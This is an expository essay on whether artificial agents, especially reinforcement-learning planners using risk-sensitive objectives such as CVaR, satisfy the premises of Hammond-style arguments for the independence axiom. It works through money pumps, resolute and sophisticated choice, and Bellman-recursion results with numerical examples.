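# Which dynamic-choice assumptions artificial agents actually satisfy

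## The argument for independence and the three premises it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the products, then picks the option with the largest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached, and showed that an agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility.

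The usual list has four axioms. Completeness says that the agent can compare any two lotteries, transitivity that its preferences do not run in a circle, and continuity that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. The fourth is the independence axiom. If the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, then mixing both with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, must leave the preference unchanged. Write ApC for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence then says that whoever prefers A to B also prefers ApC to BpC, for any p above 0 and below 1. The chance of C is the same either way, so it should not affect the comparison. (Applied to a program, "prefers" means only that its choice rule ranks one option above another.)

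Many people's preferences violate the axiom. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who prefers 1 million dollars for sure to an even chance of 3 million, yet prefers a one-in-three chance of 3 million to a two-in-three chance of 1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options, so switching violates independence. Maurice Allais made choices of this kind famous in 1953. Some artificial agents violate the axiom by design. An engineer who wants a robot or a trading program to guard against its worst days may give it an objective that depends only on bad outcomes, and such objectives are generally not expected utilities.

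People have long disagreed about whether anything is wrong with such an agent. The most influential argument against it is that an agent that violates independence will act against its own interests when choices come in stages. This argument needs three premises: the agent ignores branches that can no longer happen, treats a lottery over lotteries as one lottery, and foresees its own later choices. Philosophers mostly argue about whether a rational person must satisfy these premises, but with a program we can also ask whether it does satisfy them.

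### From choice in stages to independence

A decision tree is a diagram of a staged choice. Chance determines what happens at some nodes, and the agent chooses at others. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that a few conditions on behaviour in such trees rule out violations of independence. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) restates the theorem for an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who satisfies history-independent evaluation and reduction of compound lotteries. Such an agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that it always carries out the plan it ranked first at the outset, if and only if its preferences satisfy independence.

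History-independent evaluation means that at a decision node the agent ranks its options only by what can still happen. Hammond calls this "consequentialism", which is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name, and other philosophers call it separability. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that it requires an agent to choose alike at two nodes with identical subtrees, whatever larger trees surround them. Reduction means that the agent values a lottery with several stages the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

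The relevant half of the proof starts with an agent that prefers A to B. The agent faces a tree in which, with probability p, it reaches a node and picks A or B, and otherwise it gets C. At the node, it can no longer get C. By history-independence, it chooses as it would in a bare choice between A and B, so it takes A. If it is dynamically consistent, it did not rank the plan "take B" above the plan "take A" at the start. By reduction, it treats those plans as the lotteries BpC and ApC, so it does not prefer BpC to ApC.

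Strictly, that is only the weakest form of independence, which forbids an outright reversal. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) sorts the versions by strength and notes that the weakest, together with the other axioms, does not imply expected utility theory. His money-pump argument needs completeness, transitivity and a mild principle about dominated lotteries to rule out an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures. The distinction matters for the Allais pattern, which by itself violates neither of the versions that concern only strict preference. It matters less for the agents below, whose preferences reverse outright.

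Hammond's original premises also included an unrestricted domain, meaning that the agent's decision rule must cover every logically possible finite tree over the given consequences. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) lists this premise in a plain-language summary that the model Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond approved. The proof needs the premise so that it can build whatever tree exposes a violation. An artificial agent that meets only a narrow range of trees may never face the one that would expose its violation. In the comments on that post, Anthony DiGiovanni raised a second limit, that the theorem restricts an agent's outward behaviour but leaves open what procedure the agent should use to decide.

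Hammond later rebuilt the result around regret in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). The guiding example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted by a radio that raises the price to $2,228.41, then notices that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. The relevant regret comes from a mistake the buyer could have foreseen, not from bad luck. Preferences that let an agent avoid all such mistakes in every finite tree must again satisfy independence.

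### The example tree

A numerical example shows the conflict. With probability 0.75, the agent gets 0 and the episode ends. With probability 0.25, it reaches a decision node, where it can take 3000 for sure or a gamble that gives 4000 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. We call this the example tree and its two plans "sure" and "gamble". At the start, "sure" gives a 0.25 chance of 3000 and "gamble" gives a 0.20 chance of 4000.

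Suppose the agent now has a common risk-averse objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level a is the average outcome over the worst fraction a of cases, so level 1 gives the ordinary mean. This example uses level 0.85, which leaves the best 15 percent of cases out of the average.

At the start, the worst 85 percent of outcomes under "sure" consist of 75 percentage points of zero and 10 points of 3000, which average 0.10 × 3000 / 0.85 = 352.9. Under "gamble", they consist of 80 points of zero and 5 points of 4000, which average 0.05 × 4000 / 0.85 = 235.3. At the node, the gamble has only 20 points of zero, so its worst 85 percent include 65 points of 4000 and average 0.65 × 4000 / 0.85 = 3058.8.

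| Where the agent evaluates | "Sure" | "Gamble" | Higher CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 352.9 | 235.3 | "Sure" |
| At the decision node | 3000 | 3058.8 | "Gamble" |

The agent initially prefers "sure" but prefers the gamble if it reaches the node. If A is the gamble, B the sure 3000, C the zero and p 0.25, this violates even the weakest version of independence. The same algebra gives a reversal at every level between 0.80 and 0.95. The reversal runs the opposite way from the human pattern in Gustafsson's example, where people prefer the sure thing on its own but prefer the gamble once both options carry a large chance of nothing.

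An expected-utility maximizer cannot get into this position. Its value for ApC minus its value for BpC is p times the difference between its values for A and B, because the contribution of C cancels. If it maximizes the mean, "gamble" is ahead by 50 at the start (800 against 750), which is a quarter of its 200 advantage at the node (3200 against 3000). The agent will follow its plan regardless of whether it considers dead branches or can predict its own choices. It therefore passes trivially, and its behavior in such a tree is no evidence about the premises, so testing them requires agents with other attitudes to risk.

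Gustafsson argues that the reversal exposes the agent to a money pump, a set-up in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision tree in advance. In the example tree, his Independence Money Pump starts with the agent holding "sure", which pays 3000 if the agent reaches the node and 0 otherwise. Before the chance event is resolved, a trader offers to lock that holding in for a fee of 100. If the agent declines and reaches the node, the trader will offer to swap the 3000 for the gamble.

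The agent reasons backwards. At the node it would accept the swap, since 3058.8 is more than 3000. Declining the lock therefore amounts to choosing "gamble", which is worth 235.3 at the start. Paying for the lock leaves the agent with 2900 or −100. Subtracting 100 from every outcome lowers CVaR by exactly 100, so this option is worth 252.9, and the agent pays. If it had declined both offers, it would have had 3000 or 0, which is 100 better in either case. Any fee below about 117.6 has the same effect.

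The argument uses each premise at a different step. A history-independent agent accepts the swap because, at the node, it no longer weighs the zero branch. Reduction turns "a quarter chance of a gamble that pays off four times in five" into a one-in-five chance of 4000, which gives the figure of 235.3. The third premise, foresight, is that the agent correctly predicts its later choices. Hammond's theorem does not assume foresight, but the money pump needs it, because only an agent that foresees the swap has a reason to pay to prevent it.

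Critics have long complained that backward reasoning assumes too much foresight, because it requires an agent to trust its later rationality even at a node it could reach only by an irrational move. Gustafsson replies by using trees in which the choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the decision problem, as buying the lock does here. The agent then needs to trust itself only at nodes it can reach without a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, have since given an argument with equally modest assumptions against agents that dislike, or like, unknown probabilities.

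Gustafsson's 2020 argument against the Allais pattern does not assume foresight. In its decision problem, chance first sends the agent to one of two decision nodes. At each node, the agent follows its preference and takes a slightly worsened version of one option. These choices make up a plan in which every outcome is a little worse than an equally likely outcome of the plan the agent passed over. The argument does assume that the better plan was open to the agent. Someone who thinks an agent can only do what its later preferences will let it do can reject that assumption.

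### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decision theorists distinguish agents by how they handle a plan they will later prefer to abandon. A naive chooser starts the plan that looks best now and later abandons it. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute chooser keeps to its original plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in a 1990 book.

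| Chooser | History-independence | Reduction | Foresight | In the example tree, with CVaR at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Plans "sure", then takes the gamble |
| Sophisticated | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Expects to gamble, and pays to lock in the 3000 |
| Resolute | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Plans "sure" and takes the 3000 |

Only the sophisticated chooser satisfies all three premises, and it buys the lock. The naive chooser declines the lock because it wrongly expects to keep its 3000 anyway, but other traders can still exploit it. Suppose it holds the gamble, and a trader charges it 50 to swap the gamble for "sure" before chance moves, then another 50 to swap back at the node. It accepts each offer (302.9 against 235.3, then 2958.8 against 2950) and ends up with the gamble it began with, 100 poorer if it reached the node and 50 poorer if it did not.

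The resolute chooser loses nothing to either trader. It correctly foresees that it will stick to its plan, so it doesn't need a lock. But it violates history-independence. At the node, it takes 3000 because of a zero it has already avoided, even though the gamble scores higher when judged by what can still happen.

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave another argument that branches no longer possible can still matter to a choice. In his example, as Gustafsson retells it, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it but prefers to toss a coin, and once Abigail has won the toss, she prefers to give it to Abigail. Her preference seems reasonable, and it seems to depend on a branch that did not happen. Gustafsson replies that fairness is part of what she cares about, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets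 the treat" are different outcomes. Described that way, her preference depends only on outcomes that are still possible.

An agent can also avoid the argument's conclusion by giving up reduction. Etchart-Vincent notes that experimental subjects often violate reduction and that the economist Uzi Segal had developed theories without it, though she finds the resulting calculations in decision trees awkward. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that if rationality requires sophistication, as they say most decision theorists believe, an agent can justify violating independence-like conditions only where reduction or history-independence fails. They think both can reasonably fail when an agent values the chances themselves, as the mother with the coin might.

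### The case against resolute choice

Resoluteness stops the money pump, so the argument for independence depends on showing that resoluteness is not a reasonable way to choose. Gustafsson finds six versions of it in the literature and rejects them all.

In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan even though, at the node, it prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already covers everything the agent cares about and the reason for the plan no longer applies. In a second version, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that at the node it prefers the 3000. But then it has escaped by replacing its original preferences, which is close to conceding that something was wrong with them. In a third version, the plan removes the agent's ability to deviate. Gustafsson observes that people who make plans seem to keep that ability. A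 way to remove it would also be an extra option at the first node, and a trader can charge for it.

Two more versions appeal to a desire for steadfastness. If this is a second-order desire, above the agent's ordinary preferences, Gustafsson asks why it does not belong among them. If it does, the outcomes must include whether the agent kept its plan, or whether it got pumped. He replies that neither fact gives the agent a reason at the node, because the chance to keep something for free has gone and giving weight to it would be honouring a sunk cost. The sixth and mildest version requires only that an agent keep its plan unless it prefers to deviate. The agent in the example tree does prefer to deviate, so this version does not protect it.

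The third version is a strained account of human planning, but it fairly describes a program that works out a complete table of actions once, at the start, and afterwards only looks them up, because such a program cannot reconsider. Gustafsson's other objection still applies, since building the machine that way was a choice somebody made outside the tree. His distinction between money pumps and money-pump *arguments* is also relevant, because the lookup table protects the agent from the trader but this protection does little to vindicate the preferences that went into the table.

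Critics disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes the result as a stalemate. Teddy Seidenfeld accepts that agents who violate independence will act as alleged but denies that this is irrational, because they had no better option. McClennen accepts that the behaviour would be irrational but denies that the agents must engage in it. According to the 2018 paper, the two sides apply different standards, and the argument for independence fails on both. If an agent's attitudes to lotteries are among its ultimate ends, the behaviour serves those ends at the moment of choice. If only outcomes ultimately matter, the behaviour is a failure, but nothing stops the agent from avoiding it by being resolute.

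The dispute resumed in 2026 on the forum LessWrong, where Ihor Kendiukhov argued in *On The Independence Axiom* that independence is sufficient for avoiding exploitation but not necessary. He wrote that an agent can drop history-independence and keep dynamic consistency. His main example was ergodicity economics, a research programme that ranks gambles by how fast a single agent's wealth grows over time. He presented it as a natural form of resolute choice.

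Kendiukhov first claimed that sophisticated choosers were also safe from money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, they are not, and Kendiukhov added a correction. The lock in the example tree is one case where a sophisticated chooser is not safe. Thornley also raised Gustafsson's argument against resolute choice, that the agent either acts against its preferences at the node or has changed them. Kendiukhov answered that his agent does neither, because at every node it prefers the best whole trajectory, and that preference never changes.

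Other commenters objected to the example itself. One argued that an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility would make the same choices, so it was unclear that independence failed. Kendiukhov replied that the log-utility maximizer and the agent in the example choose differently when gains add up instead of compounding. Another commenter objected that sticking to a plan doesn't show that an agent has dropped history-independence, because expected-utility maximizers stick to their plans too. I think nobody in the thread answered this objection. Showing that an agent drops history-independence requires a tree in which a fresh evaluation at some node would depart from the plan, but the agent follows the plan anyway.

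The example tree is such a case. In a sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, Kendiukhov took the more cautious position that coherence is a property of three things taken together: how an agent scores gambles, what it supposes when it weighs an action, and how its earlier plans bind its later choices.

### Four ways the past can matter

Almost any useful agent responds to its past, so a test of history-independence has to distinguish harmless responses from the rest.

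The past can be evidence about the future. An agent that has seen a coin land heads ninety times in a hundred should bet differently from one that has not. This is consistent with history-independence, because the past flips affect the bet only by changing the agent's estimate of what can still happen.

An outcome can also include reward the agent has already collected. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer's utility is the square root of its total winnings. If it reaches the node with nothing, it takes the sure 3000 (an expected utility of 54.8, against 50.6 for the gamble). If it arrives with 100,000 from earlier rounds, it takes the gamble (321.2, against 320.9 for the sure 3000). Its history changes its choice only because every final total now includes the earlier winnings, and it still ranks its options by the totals it can reach.

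The resolute chooser breaches history-independence by letting a branch that did not happen affect its choice. It takes the 3000 because there was once a 0.75 chance of nothing, though that chance is no longer part of any outcome it can reach. Giving weight to a sunk cost, a past expense that no remaining option can recover, also breaches history-independence. A sunk cost is easy to confuse with reward already counted, because a past loss also lowers every final total, and an agent may reasonably become more careful when it is poorer. The breach occurs only if the loss changes the choice beyond its effect on those totals.

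These lines hold only if someone fixes what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are described finely enough ("3000, having kept my plan"), any behaviour counts as history-independent. Kendiukhov complained that this makes independence unfalsifiable. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as distinct only if a rational agent may care about the difference. The dispute is then about which differences those are. The problem is smaller for many artificial agents, because the designer has specified a reward and the outcome is the total reward. Language models have no such definition of an outcome, so an experimenter has to supply one.

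### Testing the premises on an artificial agent

Designers of such agents usually model staged choice as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over an episode. A value function estimates, for each state or action, how good the rest of the episode will be. Hammond's theorem has a counterpart for value functions. An agent can eliminate the CVaR reversal by keeping a suitable running record in its state.

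An agent whose policy depends only on the current state can still violate history-independence, because it may have weighed other branches when it selected that policy. For example, it may have chosen "at the node, take 3000" at the start because of the zero branch. A test therefore has to change the tree around the node and let the agent choose again.

The test for history-independence keeps the decision node as it is and replaces the 0 on the other branch with 10,000. Under CVaR at 0.85, evaluated from the start, "gamble" is now worth 8000 and "sure" 7941.2, so a resolute agent switches from the sure 3000 to the gamble. A history-independent agent takes the gamble in both trees. The test for sunk costs charges the agent a fee before the node in one run and adds the same amount to every remaining payoff. The final totals then match those of a run without the fee, and the agent's choices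 should match too.

A test of reduction should contain no decision nodes, since otherwise the agent's predictions about its own choices would affect the result. An experimenter can offer the agent a 0.25 chance of a ticket that pays 4000 with probability 0.8, then a single draw that pays 4000 with probability 0.2, and find the smallest sure sum the agent would accept in place of each. If the two sums differ, the agent violates reduction.

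An experimenter can test foresight by asking the agent, before chance moves, what it will do at the node, and comparing the answer with what it does there. If the agent cannot report a forecast, the experimenter can offer it the lock at a fee of 100 instead. A sophisticated CVaR agent buys the lock, while naive and resolute agents decline it. Their choices at the node then distinguish them, since the naive agent gambles and the resolute one takes the 3000. An agent that maximizes the mean also declines the lock and then gambles, but it has no reversal to foresee. The experimenter must therefore first check that the agent picks "sure" when its choice at the start is binding and free.

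## Agents that compute values backwards from the end

Many artificial agents estimate the return from each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to compute these estimates by starting at the end of the episode and working back one step at a time. Decision theorists expect a sophisticated chooser to reason in the same order, so these agents come closest to the agent described in the argument for independence.

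### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

The number to compute is the Q-value of an action in a state: the expected return if the agent takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The Bellman equation ties it to the Q-values one step later. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, use a version for episodes with a fixed number of steps. In simplified notation it is

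Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σ p(x′) · max Q(x′, a′)

Here x is the state, a is the action and r is the expected immediate reward. The sum adds the highest Q-value available in each possible next state x′, weighted by that state's probability. After the last step, every Q-value is 0.

In the example tree, a program that maximizes the mean begins at the decision node. The sure option is worth 3000 and the gamble 0.8 × 4000 = 3200. The program records the gamble as its choice and passes 3200 back to the start, where it computes 0.25 × 3200 + 0.75 × 0 = 800. It makes one comparison per state instead of comparing whole plans, of which there would be about a million with twenty decisions in a row.

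This calculation requires the probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, doesn't need them. The agent keeps a table of guesses at the Q-values and updates it as it acts. After each step it forms a target, the reward it just received plus its highest current guess for the next state. It then moves the old guess a small fraction of the way towards the target. If the fraction is 0.1 and the guess for the gamble is 3000, a win moves the guess to 3100 and a loss moves it to 2700. Since wins come four times in five, the guess tends to rise until it fluctuates around 3200. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under suitable conditions, the guesses converge to the true Q-values.

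Such an agent looks up its current state and takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it acts the same way at any two nodes that count as the same state, whatever happened before. The table can't hold a plan chosen for the sake of other branches, because the program computes the values at a node using only the rewards that come after it, before it processes anything earlier. Changing the 0 on the other branch of the example tree to 10,000 leaves the entries for the decision node the same. This holds for any objective the program applies at that node, so these agents satisfy history-independence by construction.

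### Carrying the whole distribution of returns

The ordinary recursion works for the mean, but it cannot carry CVaR, because one number per state is too little. At level 0.85, the gamble in the example tree has the same CVaR at the node as a sure 3058.8. Put both behind a 0.75 chance of nothing, and the gamble is worth 235.3 while the sure sum is worth 359.9. (A program could apply CVaR afresh at every step, but that would be a different objective.)

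The remedy is to pass back more information. Distributional reinforcement learning methods estimate the whole probability distribution of the return. Marthe and colleagues describe an idealized planner of this kind. At each state, it computes the distribution of the return for each action, scores each distribution by the chosen objective, and keeps the best. It then moves back one step. For each action there, it mixes the distributions it kept, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, adds the immediate reward, and scores the result.

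This planner satisfies all three premises. It satisfies history-independence because at each node it scores only distributions that begin there. It satisfies reduction because it multiplies probabilities through the stages and scores the result, so two lotteries with the same final odds get the same score. It satisfies foresight, provided its model of the process is right, because the distribution it passes back from a node is that of the action it will take there.

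The agent is therefore a sophisticated chooser, and it pays for the lock. Without the lock, it discards "sure" at the node, before its calculation reaches the start, and ends up with a plan worth 235.3 by its own objective, a third less than the 352.9 it could have had.

Seidenfeld defended such agents by arguing that they had no better option. Whether that is true of a program depends on which parts of it count as the agent. A two-line table with the entry "at the node, take 3000" would have achieved the 352.9. The environment allows this, and the only obstacle is the instruction to pick the highest score at every node. A designer who cares about the CVaR of the whole episode has good reason to change that instruction.

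### What a summary of the distribution loses

No practical program can track exact distributions over a long episode, because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Programs instead keep a summary, such as 200 quantiles, which are the levels that given fractions of the returns fall below. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) asked which summaries suffice. They call a set of statistics *Bellman closed* if a program can compute those statistics at one state from the reward and their values at the next states, using a rule that works in every process.

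The mean is Bellman closed by itself, and so are the mean and variance together. More generally, the first K moments (the averages of the return, its square and so on up to the Kth power) form a closed set. Rowland and colleagues proved that, with discounting, these are essentially the only finite closed sets among statistics that average some function of the return. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) adds that the maximum and minimum, which are not averages, can also be closed. Quantiles are not closed, and the same paper says that no extra statistics will make them closed.

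An agent that computes values backwards can violate reduction, which requires valuing a two-stage lottery the same as a one-stage lottery with the same final odds. Suppose a program keeps only the median of each lottery. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing has a median of 100, so the program stores it as 100. It then values a 0.6 chance of the ticket as a 0.6 chance of 100, which also has a median of 100. The one-stage lottery with the same final odds pays 100 with probability 0.36, so its median is 0. The program values the two lotteries differently because storing only the ticket's median discards the 0.4 chance that the ticket pays nothing.

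The violation shrinks as the number of quantiles grows. Marthe and colleagues prove that with N quantiles the estimated distribution lies within a distance of (number of steps × range of returns) / (2N) from the true one. On a 70-step chain with 1000 quantiles, the actual error was about half that bound. Small errors can still change a choice. Rowland and colleagues built a five-state process in which two programs, one using quantiles and the other a fixed grid of outcomes, picked the action with the lower mean because their summaries left out the tails. An agent of this type therefore satisfies reduction only approximately, even in a small process that it knows completely.

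### Which objectives the recursion can optimize

The idealized planner cannot optimize CVaR in the example tree. If this planner, which carries the full distribution, cannot optimize an objective, then backward recursions that carry less cannot either. Marthe and colleagues show that an objective must meet two conditions for the planner to be able to optimize it in every process.

One assumption is independence. Suppose an objective ranks lottery A at least as high as B, but ranks a mixture of B and C above the same mixture of A and C. In a tree where chance leads either to C or to a node where the agent picks A or B, the planner settles on A at the node before it considers C. It therefore returns the mixture of A and C, even though the plan with B scores higher. The example tree shows this failure.

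Hammond's theorem relies on the same kind of tree, but the conclusion here is about an algorithm, not about whether violating independence is irrational. If an engineer gives this planner an objective that violates independence, there is some process in which the planner's plan scores worse on that objective than the best available plan.

The other condition, a translation property, is that adding the same fixed amount to every outcome must not reverse a ranking. Suppose the planner receives a fixed reward and then chooses between A and B. It compares A and B without the earlier reward, so it picks the wrong one if including that reward would have reversed the ranking.

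The agent whose utility is the square root of its total winnings fails this condition. If it has already collected 100,000, it should gamble at the node, but the planner counts only future rewards and so takes the sure 3000, as if the agent had arrived with nothing. This agent maximizes expected utility, so the argument for independence does not count against it. The planner fails because its state omits past reward, and adding a record of that reward would fix the problem.

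Together the two conditions leave very little. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous objective that satisfies independence ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function f. Now take an even chance of 0 or h, and let φ(h) be the sure sum that the agent finds exactly as good. By the translation property, the two must remain equally good when any amount x is added to all the outcomes:

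½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = β f′(x), where β is a constant. If β is 0, f is a straight line and the objective is the mean. Otherwise f is an exponential. In either case, the agent's aversion to a given gamble cannot depend on its current wealth.

| Objective | Independence | Translation | Recursion finds the best plan in every process |
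|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Square root of total return | Yes | No | No |
| CVaR | No | Yes | No |
| Median | No | Yes | No |

Exponential utility scores a distribution of returns X as (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)]. A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse, a positive one makes it risk-seeking, and as λ approaches 0 the score approaches the mean. Ronald Howard and James Matheson gave a Bellman equation for it in 1972. With λ at −0.001, the gamble in the example tree is worth 1538.7 at the node, far below the sure 3000. At the start, "sure" is worth 271.2 and "gamble" 218.6. With λ closer to zero than about −0.00014, the gamble is worth more in both places. No value of λ produces a reversal. Vivek Borkar developed a version of Q-learning for this objective, so an agent can learn these values without knowing the probabilities.

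An engineer can therefore combine risk aversion with an exact backward recursion, but only risk aversion of this one kind. Marthe and colleagues note that developers use distributional methods with other objectives, such as CVaR. These methods are not guaranteed to find the best plan under such objectives, although in some experiments they learned faster or earned a higher average return.

The theorem covers only episodes of finite length without discounting, where a late reward counts as much as an early one. Discounting shrinks later returns as well as shifting them, and exponential utility then fails the corresponding condition. A program can still optimize exponential utility by changing λ from step to step, but its policy must then depend on the time as well as the state. The theorem also assumes continuity, meaning that a small change in outcomes changes the score only slightly. Quantiles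 such as the median are not continuous, but they violate independence, which applies even without continuity.

The result also concerns all possible processes, so working backwards with CVaR can still find the best plan in some of them. If the 0 in the example tree is replaced with 10,000, "gamble" is the better plan at the start too, and the planner finds it. An agent that only meets trees like that one can therefore work backwards with CVaR and do just as well. Hammond's theorem is likewise about all possible trees, so it doesn't settle what holds for an agent that meets only some of them.

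### From preferences over histories to rewards

Marthe and colleagues derive independence from an algorithm. Other researchers assume it and study what else an agent's preferences must satisfy before a designer can express them as a reward at each step. In their setting the outcomes are whole histories, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms alone allow the best action to depend on everything that has happened. For example, a robot may reach a corridor from the kitchen or from the garage, and its owner may want it to leave the way it came. That preference is consistent with expected utility, but a policy cannot carry it out if its only input is that the robot is in the corridor.

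Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add an axiom they call memorylessness. If the agent prefers one lottery over future paths to another, it must still prefer it when the same past is placed in front of both. They prove that preferences satisfy this and the usual four axioms exactly when each step has a reward r and a positive multiplier m such that

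utility of (step, then future) = r + m × utility of future

If the world is Markovian and the agent computes value at each step as the reward plus a nonnegative multiplier times the value of the next step, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. A multiplier of 1 at every step gives the ordinary sum of rewards, and a constant multiplier below 1 gives discounting.

Exponential utility also fits this form. If it is scaled so that a total return of R has utility (exp(λR) − 1)/λ, then adding a step with reward c before any future multiplies that future's utility by exp(λc) and adds (exp(λc) − 1)/λ. The two objectives that Marthe and colleagues' theorem allows are therefore both memoryless. They differ in the multiplier, which is always 1 for expected total return and exp(λc) for exponential utility.

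Memorylessness is a stronger condition than history-independence. A history-independent agent gives no weight to branches that did not happen, and a memoryless agent also ranks futures the same way whatever its past. The square-root agent is history-independent but not memoryless, because its past winnings change which gamble it prefers.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) replaces memorylessness with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. The hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. When γ, the paper's name for the multiplier, is 1, the axiom requires that an agent facing a fair coin toss between two histories not care which of them has an extra step added at the front. Other values of γ change the odds of the coin. Together with the four standard axioms, temporal γ-indifference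 is equivalent to having a reward and a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each step. If the multiplier may also exceed 1, the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness.

They also describe a risk-sensitive goal that no such reward can express. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its objective is the mean of the total minus a penalty times the variance. With a penalty of 4, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which is worth 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is worth 1 because the variance is zero. The best policy must therefore remember the first reward.

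Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal indifference and point out that adding information to the state can repair it. The added information lets the policy distinguish the two cases, but the agent's preferences also violate independence, because it prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1 yet prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 2 or 1. A planner that works backwards would take the 1 at both nodes even if it could see the first reward, because each choice on its own has no variance. To guarantee a total of 1, an agent that has already received 1 must turn down another 1, as a resolute chooser would, so that its total matches the one in the branch where it first received nothing.

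Designers often tell an agent to maximize reward while keeping the expected value of a second quantity under a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can violate independence, because an option that exceeds the limit on its own may satisfy it when mixed with one that falls below it.

### How closely trained networks follow the recursion

Most modern agents have too many states to list in a table, so they train a neural network to estimate the Q-values. The agent uses its estimate for an early action to forecast how its later choices will turn out, so its foresight is only as good as that estimate. If the CVaR planner in the example tree overestimated the value of declining the lock by 7.5 percent, it would decline the lock, as a naive chooser does.

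History-independence can also weaken in a network. In a table, changing the reward on one branch doesn't affect the entries for another. A network uses the same weights for all states, so retraining it after changing that reward from 0 to 10,000 may shift its estimates at the decision node. An experimenter could mistake this side effect of learning for resoluteness, even though no plan caused it.

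Developers usually train these networks to reduce the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied networks that estimate the value of a fixed policy, and compared the Bellman error with the value error, the difference between the estimate and the true value. Both errors are zero when the Bellman equation holds exactly in every state, but a small Bellman error doesn't guarantee a small value error.

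The Bellman error can be small even when the value estimates are far off, partly because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation cancel. Suppose every estimate is 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99. The left side is then 100 too high, the right side is 99 too high, and the Bellman error is only 1. At this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If the estimates for all actions are too high by the same amount, the agent's choices do not change.

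Missing data is a more serious problem. In an environment with two states and no rewards, a data set might contain the step from the first state to the second but no step out of the second. A network can then assign the first state any value, as long as it assigns the second a matching one. The equation holds exactly on all the data, but the values can be wrong by any amount.

Fujimoto and colleagues found both effects in simulated robots. They compared networks trained to minimize the Bellman error directly with networks trained by fitted Q-evaluation, which holds the target fixed during each update. On the humanoid task, with data from a slightly noisy version of the policy, direct minimization reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53, but its value error was 69 percent of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 137.83 and a value error of 3 percent. When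 the data came from the policy itself, both methods had value errors of at most 16 percent on all five tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning that the Bellman error is a poor proxy for accuracy, and adds that in deep reinforcement learning each update changes the targets as well as the estimates.

Errors in an agent's value estimates can grow with distance from the end of the episode. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on a "combination lock", a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which computes its training target from the value estimate one step ahead, with a version that uses the estimate 64 steps ahead. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version had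 much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, explain the pattern with a short derivation. Along a fixed path without discounting, the value error at any state equals the sum of the one-step errors from there to the end. If those errors were independent noise of constant size, their sum would grow with the square root of the path's length, so a lock eight times as long would have less than three times the error. In the experiment, lengthening the lock from 512 to 4096 states increased the error by three orders of magnitude, which such noise cannot explain. All the networks had a million updates, which may have been too few for the longer locks.

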